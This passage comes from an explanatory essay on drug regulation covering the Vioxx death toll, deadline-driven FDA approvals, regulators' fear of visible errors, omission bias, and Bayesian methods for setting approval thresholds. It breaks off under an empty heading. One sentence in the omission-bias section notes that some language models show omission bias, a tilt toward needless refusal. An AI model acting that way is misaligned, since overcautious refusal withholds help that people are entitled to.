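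Philipson and colleagues estimated the harm from the nine drugs that companies had submitted under the first two acts and later withdrew for safety reasons. The FDA's database of voluntary reports linked these drugs to 3,252 deaths. The researchers compared each patient's age with normal life expectancy and calculated 55,600 lost life-years. They called this an "extreme upper bound" because they assumed that the FDA would never have approved any of the nine without the acts, that none of the drugs helped anyone, and that the patients who died were otherwise of average health. But they left out about 16,000 reported hospitalisations that patients survived, and their calculation relies on the reports being reasonably complete.

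### Vioxx and the missing reports

Doctors, patients and companies report only some of the harm that drugs do. The FDA warns that its database cannot show how often a side effect occurs, and a review of such reporting systems found that 94% of adverse events went unreported for some types of drug. A 2024 reply to Philipson and colleagues recalculated the harm from the arthritis painkiller Vioxx, which was on sale from 1999 to 2004. The database contained 1,349 deaths linked to Vioxx. If those were 6% of the true number, the total would be about 22,500.

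The reply used a higher figure, from a study led by the FDA epidemiologist whose contested estimate Carpenter and Ting cite. That study put the number of extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths caused by Vioxx at 88,000 to 140,000. The rest is multiplication:

- **Deaths:** 44% of such cases are fatal, which gives 38,720 to 61,600 deaths.
- **Life-years:** each death cost 16.2 years on average, which gives about 627,000 to 998,000 life-years, or 11 to 18 times the total that Philipson and colleagues had found for all nine drugs.
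- **Money:** at $100,000 to $300,000 per life-year and a discount rate of 3% or 9%, the loss is $32–232 billion.

Subtracting this harm from the highest estimate of the gain, $31 billion, turns a benefit of $14–31 billion into a loss of $1–201 billion. Both ends of that range come from mixed assumptions. The $1 billion figure, for example, comes from discounting the harm at 9% but the gain at 3%. Discounting both at 3% and valuing a life-year at $100,000 gives a loss of about $18–63 billion.

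The number of deaths is disputed. Sandra Kweder, an FDA official, objected that "these are not real deaths" but the output of a model built on assumptions. All estimates of deaths from delay also depend on assumptions, and the useful question is which ones matter. The epidemiologists had studied patients of Kaiser Permanente, a large Californian health provider, but they based their national estimate on two trials run by the manufacturer. In those trials, Vioxx doubled the risk of a heart attack at the standard dose and multiplied it by five at the high dose. The Kaiser records showed smaller increases, of 23% at the standard dose and 200% at the high dose, compared with people who had stopped taking painkillers of this kind. The 23% increase could have been due to chance, and the 200% increase was based on only ten cases. The share of heart attacks that were fatal was also lower in the Kaiser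 records, at 27%.

Using the Kaiser figures in the same calculation, with 17.6% of prescriptions at the high dose, reduces the toll to about 8,500 to 13,400 deaths. At $100,000 per life-year and a 3% discount rate, those deaths cost about $11–17 billion, and the net effect of the acts ranges from a loss of $3 billion to a gain of $20 billion. Randomised trials are normally better evidence than patient records, so the higher toll may still be the right one, but the sign of the result depends on which toll is used.

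The other weak point is the link between Vioxx and the acts. The reply concedes that the FDA might have approved the drug without them. If the acts only brought Vioxx to market a year earlier, and its maker would have withdrawn it on the same date anyway, they would account for about a fifth of its five years of use. Even on the higher toll, that share would cost $10–15 billion, less than most estimates of the gain.

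Much of the harm also came after the warning signs. In a large trial published in 2000, patients on high-dose Vioxx had five times as many heart attacks as those on an older painkiller, yet the drug stayed on sale for almost four more years. A slower review in 1999 would have postponed that harm, whereas a quicker response to the trial would have prevented much of it.

The reply's estimate of the harm is too low because it leaves out heart attacks that patients survived and does not correct the figures for the other eight drugs, whose victims presumably also went unreported. Counting Vioxx's benefits would lower the net harm, but neither side includes its pain relief or the fact that it caused fewer stomach problems than older painkillers.

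### Approvals close to a deadline

The user-fee acts gave the FDA both more money and stricter deadlines. Extra reviewers can speed up a review without making it less careful, but a deadline may push reviewers to approve a drug before settling their doubts. Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues tested this in 2008 by comparing drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times.

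After the FDA pointed out mistakes in the data, Carpenter published corrected figures but kept the conclusion, and said the agency's own records also contained errors, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. Fierce Healthcare's *Revised study still finds FDA approval rush may cause harm* reports the corrected figures. Of 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005, 15% later had severe safety problems, compared with 5% of 226 others. Those percentages represent only about 13 and 11 drugs, so reclassifying a few would noticeably change the threefold difference.

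A larger study by Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) found that decisions clustered before deadlines and that the drugs approved then had more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that this study too had clear errors in its data and left out obvious alternative explanations. Reviewers may approve straightforward drugs early and need all the available time for doubtful ones, in which case drugs approved near the deadline would be riskier even if nobody had rushed.

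*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) avoids part of this difficulty by looking at dates that have no legal force. Regulators in the United States, Europe and Asia approve far more drugs in December than in any other month. Approvals also jump in the week before Thanksgiving in the United States and in the week before Lunar New Year in Asia. Drugs approved in December have about 20% more reported adverse effects than others for the same disease, and the excess is larger in years when more of the approvals fall in December. The researchers found no sign that these drugs were more novel, or that companies had timed their applications to get December approvals.

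From this they made a rough estimate of the deaths. About 77 drugs win approval each December in the United States and the European Union, and a typical drug has 1,200 reported adverse effects, of which 7.6% are deaths:

77 × 1,200 × 20% × 7.6% ≈ 1,400 deaths a year.

Other assumptions raise the figure to as much as 9,000. The data come from voluntary reports, like those that missed most of the harm from Vioxx, so the true number could be higher. Cohen and colleagues object to giving a drug a weaker test because of the date, and they suggest a second look in January at drugs approved in the year-end rush. They do not conclude that regulators should approve fewer drugs. They had no data on the patients whom the December drugs helped, and if the usual standard is too strict, a hurried review may do more good than harm.

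### How a few large errors decide the balance

The share of approved drugs that were later withdrawn stayed at 2–3% before and after the user-fee acts. This is reassuring only if withdrawn drugs are similar, but they differ widely. Among the nine in the account, the muscle relaxant rapacuronium had 11 reported deaths, while Americans filled more than 100 million prescriptions for Vioxx. Philipson and colleagues acknowledge that, with so few withdrawals, their test would probably have missed a real change in the rate. The test also could not have detected a change in how many people took each withdrawn drug.

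Faster approval of the same 284 drugs produced an average gain of $62–109 million per drug. Vioxx cost about $49 billion, based on the reply's lower death toll, a value of $100,000 per life-year and a 3% discount rate. That equals the gain from at least 450 average drugs. One bad quick approval could therefore cancel the gains from hundreds of good ones.

The harm from delay can be just as concentrated in a few cases. Some of the largest estimates of deaths from delay are for beta blockers alone. By Mulligan's lowest estimate, delaying approval of the COVID-19 vaccines by about three weeks would have cost as much as the highest estimate of the user-fee acts' total gains, even after adjusting for inflation. He suspects that the costs of approval barriers have a "fat right tail", meaning that rare cases make up much of the total. Peltzman's data could not show this because they included no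 severe pandemic.

Studies of typical drugs are therefore weak evidence on whether faster approval does more good than harm, and a verdict based on one period depends heavily on whether that period included a pandemic or a drug like Vioxx. The average length of a review may also be the wrong thing to argue about, because measures such as restricting Vioxx after the 2000 trial, or paying for vaccine factories before the trials were finished, change the outcome of the largest cases without changing the ordinary review.

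## Why approvers fear visible errors more than invisible ones

Wrongly approving or withholding a single drug can lead to thousands of deaths, but the official who decides risks only a career and a reputation, which depend on the errors other people notice.

Suppose a disease kills 10,000 people a year, and a new drug would save 1,000 of them but kill 50 others through liver failure. If the regulator approves the drug, doctors see a rare condition in patients who have just started taking it, and they connect the two. The 50 victims can be identified, their medical records mention the drug, and the approval is dated and signed. If the regulator refuses, 950 more people die than if it had approved the drug. But nobody can tell which 1,000 patients the drug would have saved, so no family has grounds to complain, and no journalist or politician hears about the loss.

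The political scientist David Seidman observed in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977) that critics could make almost any FDA approval look unwise by leaving out the benefits. This was easy because the benefits were "rarely so colorful or identifiable" as the injuries.

The harm from some bad approvals is hard to see too. Thalidomide caused deformities so unusual that doctors traced them to the drug within a few years, but Vioxx caused heart attacks, which are common, so most of its victims can also be detected only statistically. The harm from DES, a hormone doctors gave to pregnant women in the 1940s and 1950s to prevent miscarriage, took even longer to expose. According to testimony in the U.S. Senate's *Examination of the Pharmaceutical Industry, 1973-74* (1974), the drug did not work, and it raised the risk of vaginal cancer in the women's daughters 15 to 20 years later. People notice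 an error when the harm is distinctive and follows quickly, which is often true of bad approvals but almost never of refusals.

### Schmidt's remark about Congress

Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA from 1973 to 1976, gave the best-known description of this incentive in 1974. Seidman quotes him as saying that the agency could not find "one instance where a Congressional hearing investigated" its failure to approve a new drug, while hearings criticising approvals had been so frequent over the previous ten years that the FDA had not tried to count them. CEI quotes a somewhat different version from a 1983 book by the economists Henry Grabowski and John Vernon, in which Schmidt adds that an approval in a disputed case will probably lead to an investigation of the individuals involved, while a refusal will not.

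His claim was about particular drugs, but Congress had already held hearings on slow approval in general. In 1973 a Senate subcommittee under Gaylord Nelson spent five days on the subject, and its staff saw the hearings as a chance to refute critics such as Peltzman. Nelson demanded that Peltzman name "just one significant drug" that Britain had and the United States lacked, and said that his whole case failed if he couldn't. Peltzman mentioned two beta blockers, but replied that his estimate depended just as much on drugs that companies had never developed. Nobody could name those drugs, so Nelson's test left out part of the loss.

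At the August 1974 hearings, the FDA faced pressure from both sides. Senator Edward Kennedy opened with complaints that the agency kept useful drugs from Americans and that it let dangerous ones through. His first witnesses were eleven current and former FDA employees. In an oral history published by the FDA, a former official recalls that several reviewers complained of pressure to approve drugs they considered unproven or unsafe. Schmidt answered that the two camps were often talking about the same drugs. A cardiologist had just attacked the agency in a medical journal for holding back drugs for high blood pressure, including propranolol, and now the agency was accused of approving propranolol too readily.

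Schmidt's written statement shows the incentive more clearly than his answers do. He wrote that in difficult cases the FDA "will knowingly err in the direction of assuring safety", and he cited the absence of a major drug disaster in the country since 1962 as evidence that the system worked. If an agency measures its success by the absence of disasters, refusing a drug can never hurt its record. But Schmidt also wrote that avoidable delays to important drugs were against the public interest, and that some drugs unavailable in the United States offered modest but real gains.

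Criticism of delay had some effect even in the 1970s. In September 1974, Wardell told Kennedy's subcommittees that the FDA had "improved markedly" over the previous two and a half years, and the head of its drug bureau retracted the agency's earlier denials of a drug lag. Seidman thinks Wardell succeeded where Peltzman failed because Wardell named drugs and discussed their medical uses, while officials found an economic analysis "kind of ridiculous".

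Fear of blame also affects how an agency organises its work. In Seidman's account, an FDA official said the agency consulted outside experts because the responsibility was too heavy to bear alone, and described seeking advice as a way of "broadening responsibility". But fear does not explain every delay. The FDA approved no new heart drugs between 1968 and 1972, and staff attributed this to one person with the power to block them, who distrusted whatever companies told him and thought there were already enough drugs. A reviewer with those views would refuse just as often without the threat of congressional hearings.

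### Why punishing inaction does not cure caution

*The Wrong Kind of Information* (Kuvalekar, Ramos and Schneider, 2022) formally models the fear of visible failure. An official chooses between a risky project and a safe alternative, using two pieces of evidence. A court can later check one, such as a written report, but not the other, such as the official's professional judgement. Unbiased officials want only good projects to go ahead, while biased officials, who may be corrupt, want every project to. When a project fails, the court examines the report and punishes the official if it concludes that he was probably biased. If he chooses the safe alternative, no case reaches the court.

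Let *p* be the chance that the project succeeds and *F* the punishment after a failure. An unbiased official gains 1 from a success and loses 1 from a failure, plus the punishment, so he goes ahead only if

*p* > (1 − *p*)(1 + *F*).

An unbiased official who faces no punishment approves any project with more than a 50% chance of success, which is also what society wants. If he expects a punishment of 2 for a failure, he approves only those with more than a 75% chance, and refuses projects between 50% and 75%, which should have gone ahead. Kuvalekar and colleagues call this the "chilling effect". A biased official gains 1 whether the project succeeds or fails, so he goes ahead whenever 1 > (1 − *p*)*F*, where *p* is the chance of success and *F* is the punishment for failure.

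The hard cases have an unfavourable report. If the official's own judgement is favourable, the project is still worth approving, and the punishment must be low enough for an unbiased official to take the risk. If his judgement is also unfavourable, the project should stop, and the punishment must be high enough to deter a biased official. The table applies the paper's formulas to projects that start with a 9 in 13 chance of being good and an official whose judgement is right 75% of the time.

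| Accuracy of the report | Lowest punishment that stops the biased official | Highest punishment the unbiased official will risk |
|---|---|---|
| **70%** | 1.32 | 1.89 |
| **75%** | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| **80%** | 1.19 | 0.69 |

A punishment of 1.5 stops biased officials without frightening unbiased ones if the report is 70% accurate, but no punishment can do this at 80% accuracy. An unfavourable report then indicates a higher chance of failure, which makes both kinds of official more afraid of punishment, but the unbiased official also dislikes the failure itself. A small improvement in the evidence that outsiders can check may therefore lead to worse decisions. A large enough improvement still helps, since a nearly perfect report leaves little for judgement to add. In the main version of the model, better professional judgement always helps.

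Giving a court the power to punish excessive caution as well does not help in Kuvalekar and colleagues' model, because the court never uses it, even though it can see whether a rejected project would have succeeded. Whenever an unbiased official might approve a project, a biased one certainly would, so a refusal makes an official look less biased. Suppose there are 55 unbiased officials and 45 biased ones, and the court punishes only those it thinks are more likely biased than not. A good project receives an unfavourable report, and 20 unbiased officials refuse it out of fear. All 20 made the wrong decision, but the court punishes none of them because only unbiased officials refused.

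This result depends on two assumptions that do not hold everywhere. The first is that the court decides on punishment after the event and cannot commit to it beforehand. A fixed penalty for every false refusal, whatever the official's motives, would avoid the problem, but someone would have to establish that the refusal was false. The second is that no officials are biased against projects. If some refuse projects to protect their careers, a refusal is evidence of self-interest and the court has a reason to punish it. The model fits the 1974 hearings fairly well, because Kennedy was looking for drug company influence and had no reason to suspect a reviewer who had turned a company down.

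### Omission bias in people

People may prefer refusal even when nobody can punish them. In *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (1990), the psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked participants to imagine a flu epidemic that would kill 10 in 10,000 children. A vaccine would prevent the flu but kill some children itself, and participants stated the highest vaccine risk they would accept for their own child. Someone who cared only about survival would accept any risk below 10 in 10,000. Most participants set their limit well below that. Reluctant participants accepted about 5 on average, so they would rather leave a child exposed to twice the risk than cause a death by vaccinating. Reluctance grew when participants learned that the vaccine deaths would all occur among susceptible children whom no test could identify, although the overall risk was the same.

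Mark Spranca, Elisa Minsk and Baron studied moral judgement in *Omission and Commission in Judgment and Choice* (1991). In one story, a tennis player wants his opponent to fall ill before a match and knows the opponent is allergic to an ingredient in a salad dressing. In one version the player recommends the dressing. In the other, the opponent orders it himself and the player keeps quiet. Many participants judged the recommendation worse than the silence, although the motive and the result were the same. They tended to say that the silence had not caused the illness.

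Replications support the finding about moral judgement more strongly than the one about choices. In 2020, Jamison, Yay and Feldman published a preregistered repeat of the tennis experiment with 313 participants, who judged harm through action more immoral than harm through inaction by a little under half a standard deviation. Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb argued in 2003 that flaws in the questions could explain the vaccination results, and their own experiments found no general reluctance to vaccinate. Ritov and Baron replied with new experiments in which the bias appeared again on average, although some participants leaned towards action. A 2022 meta-analysis of 21 samples by Yeung, Yay and Feldman found an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations, which was larger for blame and moral judgement than for decisions. The margin of error was wide (0.14 to 0.77), and there were some signs of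 publication bias.

That last difference suggests that omission bias is stronger in the public, which assigns blame, than in the person who decides. An official without the bias would still have reason to refuse too often if voters, journalists and senators had it. If software replaced the official, whoever was responsible for the software would still face this pressure, and some language models show omission bias themselves.

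### When patients make refusal visible

Daniel Carpenter argues that the FDA wants to look competent and protective to several audiences at once, including doctors, companies, politicians and patients. Delay damages that reputation when the people waiting can make themselves heard, so his account predicts that the agency will be faster with some kinds of drugs than with others. If officials feared only the hearings that follow bad approvals, they would be slow with every kind.

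Carpenter tested this in a 2002 study of 450 drugs that the FDA reviewed between 1977 and 2000. The FDA approved drugs faster when the richest organisation representing patients with the disease had more money, and when the disease received more media coverage. Neither result proves that lobbying sped up approval, since a well-known disease may also attract better drugs or more experienced companies. But both results are hard to explain if approvers worry only about approving something dangerous.

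AIDS is the clearest case of delay with visible victims. The patients were often young, knew which drugs were under review and had organised themselves. In October 1988 they demonstrated at the FDA's headquarters. CEI considers the victims of delay politically invisible but treats AIDS patients as the major exception. The agency made it easier for patients to get promising drugs before approval, let individuals import unapproved medicines and began to accept data from community clinics. Protest does not explain all of the speed, because the FDA approved AZT, the first AIDS drug, in March 1987 after a record 107 days, a year and a half before the demonstration. *Regulatory Concerns Fuel Hunger in Congress for FDA Reform* (2008), an article in a health-policy journal, credits the public outcry over HIV with the wider reforms of the 1990s as well.

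Other patients copied the method. The Cato Institute (2014), which favours less regulation, describes the formal roles patients have won through three decades of activism, such as seats on advisory committees and invitations to the agency's meetings with companies. *Congressional Hearings Focus on Compassionate Use, FDA Issues* (Brennan, 2016) reports that the mother of a boy with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle disease, called on the FDA at a Senate hearing to approve a drug made by Sarepta. The agency approved it seven months later, after the head of its drug centre overruled reviewers who thought the evidence too weak.

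Schmidt's remark is out of date. In a statement for a July 2026 hearing, a House member attacked the FDA for reversing its position on a gene therapy for Huntington's disease and demanding a new trial that advocates and scientists considered unethical (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Congress has also continued to hold hearings on doubtful approvals. According to Pharmaceutical Executive, a House committee subpoenaed the FDA's criminal investigators over fraud in the testing of the antibiotic Ketek. In April 2026, Rep. Auchincloss challenged the health secretary over a decision to fast-track three psychedelic drugs, one of which the FDA had refused in 2024 (Office of Rep. Auchincloss, 2026).

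Organised patients correct the bias only for their own diseases. A boy with Duchenne already has a diagnosis and his mother knows the name of the drug, whereas people who will have a heart attack next year do not know they are waiting for one. Delaying drugs for common emergencies may therefore kill many more people than delaying drugs for rare diseases, yet cause the regulator less trouble. Pressure from patients can also lead to false approvals, because patients with no other hope may want a drug whether or not it works.

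### Whether approval slows after a scandal

If approvers fear visible errors, approvals should slow down after a scandal. The largest slowdown on record fits this. According to CEI, the average review took seven months in 1962, the year after the thalidomide disaster became known, and thirty months in 1967. But the 1962 efficacy requirement also gave reviewers much more to read. Seidman reports that the drug company Parke-Davis submitted 430 pages for a new drug in 1958 and about 72,000 for an anaesthetic in 1968. Frightened reviewers may have demanded some of those pages, but nobody can separate them from the pages the law required.

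The withdrawal of Vioxx in 2004 is a cleaner test because the standard for approval stayed the same. The FDA's drug centre approved 36 new drugs that year, 20 in 2005 and 18 in 2007. According to the 2008 article on reform, people wanted medical treatment to be as free of risk as possible. But annual counts this small also vary with the number and quality of drugs that companies submit, and 2004 was an unusually good year, so the drop is only weak evidence of fear among approvers.

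Disagreements between the agency and its outside advisers offer another test, because both have reviewed the same drug. *Blocking Breakthroughs* (2026), a report by the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, which campaigns for faster approval, says that these disputes are far more likely to end in refusal than in approval. This would happen if the people who carry the blame are more cautious than those who only advise. It would also happen if the advisers were too lenient, and a count of disputes cannot show which side was right.

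### Publishing refusal letters

Until recently, even the reasons for a refusal were mostly hidden. When the FDA declines to approve a drug, it sends the company a "complete response letter" listing the deficiencies. For decades it treated these letters as confidential, so companies decided what to tell the public. In 2015 Peter Lurie and colleagues at the FDA compared 61 letters with the companies' press releases. The press releases mentioned only 14% of the agency's statements, and in 18% of cases the company issued no press release. Seven letters reported higher death rates among patients who took the drug, and only one press release mentioned this.

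In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 letters refusing drugs that it later approved, so outsiders can now look up what the agency wanted before approving each drug and how long patients waited for it. In September the agency added 89 letters about applications that were still pending or that companies had withdrawn, and promised to publish new letters soon after sending them. Some of the letters cite doubts about safety or effectiveness, while others cite manufacturing faults, which a company may be able to correct without another trial.

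Publishing refusal letters exposes bad refusals and protects good ones. A company can no longer blame a refusal on a timid regulator while hiding a higher death rate. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance accuses the FDA of refusing drugs because of minor manufacturing problems or because the trials took place in a single region. Such complaints are easier to check when the letter is public. However, a letter lists the application's problems but does not estimate how many patients will die or go untreated while the company fixes them, so the victims of a false refusal remain anonymous.

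The effect on decisions is hard to isolate because much else at the agency changed at the same time. The House statement of July 2026 describes a departed commissioner, thousands of posts to fill and a damaged reputation that makes recruitment harder.

### Acts and omissions

Approvers could defend their caution on moral grounds, since many people think it worse to cause a death than to fail to prevent one. The legal scholars Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule deny that governments can use this defence. In *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?* (2005), they considered claims from studies that each execution deterred several murders, as many as 18 by one estimate. If those claims were true, they argued, a state without the death penalty would be choosing the policy under which more innocent people die. Unlike a private person, who can stay out of other people's affairs, a government always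 has some policy on what its citizens may do to each other, even if that policy is to leave things as they are.

Later reviews found the deterrence studies unreliable, which undermines the example but not the argument, since the argument was conditional. Carol Steiker, another legal scholar, objected to the argument itself. She argued that an execution is a deliberate killing by the state, whereas a murder the state fails to deter is a wrong committed by someone else. On her view, justice limits what a government may do to one person for the benefit of others, however many lives are at stake.

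Steiker's objection has less force against drug approval, because a regulator that approves a medicine does not intend anyone's death. It is also unclear whether approval or refusal counts as the omission. A lifeguard who stops a bystander from throwing a rope to a drowning swimmer does something worse than one who stays on the beach and lets the swimmer drown, and defenders of the distinction between doing and allowing harm usually agree. Refusing a drug resembles stopping the bystander, because the law prevents a company that wants to sell it, a doctor who wants to prescribe it and a patient who wants to take it from doing so, while approval only lets them go ahead.

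Approval is also an assurance, which the comparison leaves out. Patients take an approved drug partly because the regulator has vouched for it, so a regulator that vouches carelessly shares responsibility for any resulting harm. The philosopher Fiona Woollard defends the distinction between doing and allowing harm by arguing that people's bodies and belongings are truly their own only if others may not impose harm on them. That reason is strongest when the injured person never accepted the risk, as with the children whose mothers took thalidomide. It is much weaker for a dying patient who understands the danger and asks for the drug anyway. The distinction may therefore justify extra caution about particular risks, but it does not make refusing approval blameless in general.

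### Trust as a reason for caution

Some of the asymmetry may be sensible even if only consequences count, because a bad approval can damage people's confidence in every other product the regulator has approved. Suppose ten million people take other medicines that prevent one death a year for every 500 users, and a scandal leads 1% of them to stop. That is 100,000 people and 200 extra deaths a year, in addition to any deaths caused by the drug in the scandal. An approver should include those 200 deaths in the expected harm of a bad approval.

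The loss of trust that follows a bad approval justifies caution only in proportion to the trust at stake, and wrongful refusals damage trust too. CEI describes AIDS patients who smuggled drugs because they no longer accepted the FDA's judgement. If people lose more confidence after a bad approval merely because they can see it, then part of that loss occurs because they don't see the harm refusals cause, and an agency could reduce it by publishing that harm.

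Regulators can also learn from bad approvals because the harm is visible. Injuries produce reports, which lead to warnings or a withdrawal, and the regulator learns what it missed. A refused drug that nobody uses produces no such evidence. In 1969, an FDA reviewer blocked Squibb's aspirin trial, which could have shown whether blocking it was a mistake.

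## How high the bar for approval should be

To call an approver too cautious, one needs a standard for how cautious it should be. The simplest comes from comparing the expected loss from each answer. Let *p* be the probability that a proposal is good, *H* the loss from permitting a bad one and *B* the loss from blocking a good one. Approval goes wrong only if the proposal is bad, so its expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *H*. Refusal goes wrong only if the proposal is good, so its expected loss is *p* × *B*. Approval is the better answer when (1 − *p*)*H* < *pB*, which rearranges to

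*p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*).

Suppose *H* = 1 and *B* = 4. The bar is then 1/5, or 20%. If a proposal has a 30% chance of being good, the expected loss is 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 from approving it and 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 from refusing it, so the approver should approve it even though it probably isn't good. If instead *H* = 4 and *B* = 1, the bar is 4/5, or 80%, and the approver should refuse a proposal that has a 70% chance of being good.

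Only the ratio of *H* to *B* matters, so an approver who cannot put a figure on either loss may still be able to use the rule. An approver who ignores the harm of refusal sets *B* to zero, which raises the bar to 100%. Fear of blame also raises the bar, but by less. The official in Kuvalekar and colleagues' model who expects a punishment of 2 for a failure acts as if *H* were 3 and *B* were 1, so he demands a 75% chance of success. The rule assumes that the approver must say yes or no on the existing evidence and cannot postpone the decision.

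### What the 2.5% standard means

Drug regulators rarely state a minimum value of *p*. They usually require that a useless drug have at most a 2.5% chance of passing its trial by luck. This limits the false-approval rate, which is the share of useless drugs that pass, but does not guarantee that 97.5% of the drugs that pass will work.

Suppose 1,000 drugs go through trials with 90% power, meaning that the trials detect 90% of the drugs that work. If 500 of the drugs work, 450 of them pass, along with 12 or 13 useless ones, so 97% of the drugs that pass work. If only 100 work, 90 of them pass, along with 22 or 23 useless ones, so 80% of the drugs that pass work.

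The standard also ignores how much harm each error does. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) point out in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* that medicine took its usual error rates from other industries, particularly manufacturing. A factory loses some money when it rejects a good batch, but patients may die if a regulator wrongly rejects a cancer drug.

### Choosing the size and cut-off of a trial

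Montazerhodjat and Lo replace the fixed standard with Bayesian decision analysis. They assign a probability to each hypothesis and a loss to each mistake, then look for the trial with the lowest expected loss. They consider two hypotheses, each with a 50% probability before the trial. Either the drug has side effects and no benefit, or it improves the average patient's result by one-eighth of a standard deviation, a measure of how much results vary between patients.

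They estimated the losses from American data on the burden of disease in 2010:

- ***B*, the loss per patient from refusing a drug that works,** is the severity of the disease. They added deaths to years lived with disability (weighted by how bad the disability is) and divided by the number of people who had the disease or died of it. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05, on a scale where 1 is death.
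- ***H*, the loss per patient from approving a useless drug,** comes from the same calculation for the side effects of medical treatment in general. It is 0.07 for every disease.

There are also losses during the trial. If the drug is useless, the patients who receive it suffer its side effects for nothing. If it works, each extra patient makes the trial longer and postpones the drug for everyone. Montazerhodjat and Lo assume that each extra patient per group costs 0.004% of what refusing the drug would cost. With *N* patients in the country, *n* patients in each group of the trial, a false-approval rate of α and a false-refusal rate of β,

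expected loss = ½(α*NH* + *nH*) + ½(β*NB* + 0.00004 × *nNB*).

The designers of a trial choose how many patients to enrol and how good the results must be for approval. A stricter cut-off reduces α but raises β. More patients can reduce both errors but prolong the trial. The method chooses the two together. For pancreatic cancer, with about 22,700 patients, the formula gives these losses for the best trial and for a conventional one:

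| Loss (a death counts as 1) | Best trial: 1,027 per group, α = 27.9% | Conventional trial: 1,345 per group, α = 2.5% |
|---|---|---|
| **If the drug is useless: wrongly approving it** | 442 | 40 |
| **If the drug is useless: side effects in the trial** | 72 | 94 |
| **If the drug works: wrongly refusing it** | 200 | 1,610 |
| **If the drug works: delay during the trial** | 661 | 866 |
| **Expected loss** | 687 | 1,305 |

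The best trial lets through eleven times as many useless drugs as the conventional one, but it misses about 1% of the drugs that work, compared with 10% for the conventional trial. Its expected loss is a little over half as large.

At the best cut-off, a drug that just qualifies for approval has a probability of working of *H*/(*H* + *B*), which is the simple rule applied to a trial. For pancreatic cancer, that is 0.07/0.78, or 9%. Most drugs that pass do better than the cut-off, so they are much more likely to work.

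### Optimal rates for different diseases

*Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), a later version of the analysis, replaces the earlier figures of 27.9% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% for prostate cancer with ranges. The table uses those ranges and takes everything else from the 2015 version.

| Disease | Severity (*B*) | Bar for *p* | Patients per group | Optimal false-approval rate |
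|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pancreatic cancer** | 0.71 | 9% | 1,027 | 23.9–27.8% |
| **Cirrhosis of the liver** | 0.49 | 13% | 1,300 | 16.6% |
| **Hypertensive heart disease** | 0.27 | 21% | 1,633 | 8.1% |
| **Prostate cancer** | 0.05 | 58% | 2,414 | 1.2–1.5% |

In the 2015 version, the optimal rate was above 2.5% for 20 of the 25 diseases. The five exceptions were prostate cancer, breast cancer, diabetes, chronic kidney disease and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Montazerhodjat and Lo call the usual standard too lenient for such diseases.

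That conclusion depends on the size of the trial. In the United States, 3.7 million people have prostate cancer, and the approval decision affects enough of them to justify a very large trial. A trial with 2,414 patients per group separates good drugs from useless ones so well that it can use a strict cut-off and still pass 98% of the drugs that work. In a conventional trial with 1,345 patients per group, the same losses give an optimal cut-off of about 4%, so the usual 2.5% is slightly too strict. The result supports larger trials for common, milder diseases more than it supports a stricter standard for the trials companies already run.

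### What the usual standard implies about the two errors

The method also runs backwards. Instead of starting from the losses and finding the best trial, one can start from a regulator's usual trial, assume that it is the best possible, and work out what the losses would have to be. At 50/50 odds, the ratio is

*H*/*B* = exp((*a*² − *b*²)/2),

where *a* and *b* are the distances, in standard deviations, that correspond to the false-approval and false-refusal rates. A false-approval rate of 2.5% gives *a* = 1.96, and a false-refusal rate of 15% gives *b* = 1.04. The ratio is then about 4, the same as in the example with an 80% bar.

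| Power of a trial with the 2.5% standard | Patients per group | Implied *H*/*B* | Implied bar for *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| **80%** | 1,005 | 4.8 | 83% |
| **85%** | 1,150 | 4.0 | 80% |
| **90%** | 1,345 | 3.0 | 75% |
| **95%** | 1,664 | 1.8 | 64% |

A regulator that requires a 2.5% significance level and 85% power acts as if approving a useless drug were four times as bad as refusing one that works. By Montazerhodjat and Lo's estimates for pancreatic cancer, refusing a drug that works is ten times as bad as approving a useless one, so the two ratios differ by a factor of about 40. The weights that the standard implies for the two errors also change with the number of patients a company enrols, although the harm of each error should depend only on the disease and the drug. A single standard for all trials therefore implies inconsistent weights.

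But we can't infer a regulator's weights from this calculation without knowing what share of drugs it expects to work. If it believes that only 10% of the drugs in trials work, the same 2.5% and 85% imply that it considers a false refusal more than twice as bad as a false approval. A regulator may therefore set a strict standard because it doubts that most drugs work, not because it cares little about patients who go without them.

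The 2.5% standard is also only part of the bar. According to the UCLA Anderson Review, the FDA decides case by case to accept a higher risk of failure for seriously ill patients with few other treatments. This flexibility brings the agency closer to the simple rule than its official standard suggests, but outsiders find it hard to check because the agency does not state the weights it uses.

### Asking patients

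Patients can supply the weights. *Patient-Centered Clinical Trial Design for Heart Failure Devices via Bayesian Decision Analysis* (Chaudhuri, Adamson and colleagues, 2023) used a survey that asked people with heart failure about hypothetical implants. The implants differed in their risk of death and complications, and in how many extra years of life they gave at two levels of physical ability. The answers showed how much risk patients would accept for an extra year of life. *H* is then the value patients lose from a device that has the risks without the benefits, and *B* is the value they lose when a better device never reaches them.

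People with a serious disease do not always want a much lower bar for approval. For a trial with 600 patients per group, the optimal false-approval rate was 3.2%, with a power of 83.2%. The optimal rate could fall below 2.5% for more dangerous devices or more risk-averse patients. At 50/50 odds, the main result implies that patients considered a false approval roughly three and a half times as bad as a false refusal, which is close to the weights implied by the usual standard.

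Six device makers and the FDA paid for the study, and Andrew Lo, who worked on all three analyses, has investments in biotechnology companies. Device makers would generally benefit from a lower bar, so a result this close to the usual standard is hard to attribute to their influence. Chaudhuri and colleagues published a spreadsheet that lets readers enter their own losses.

### How much depends on the losses

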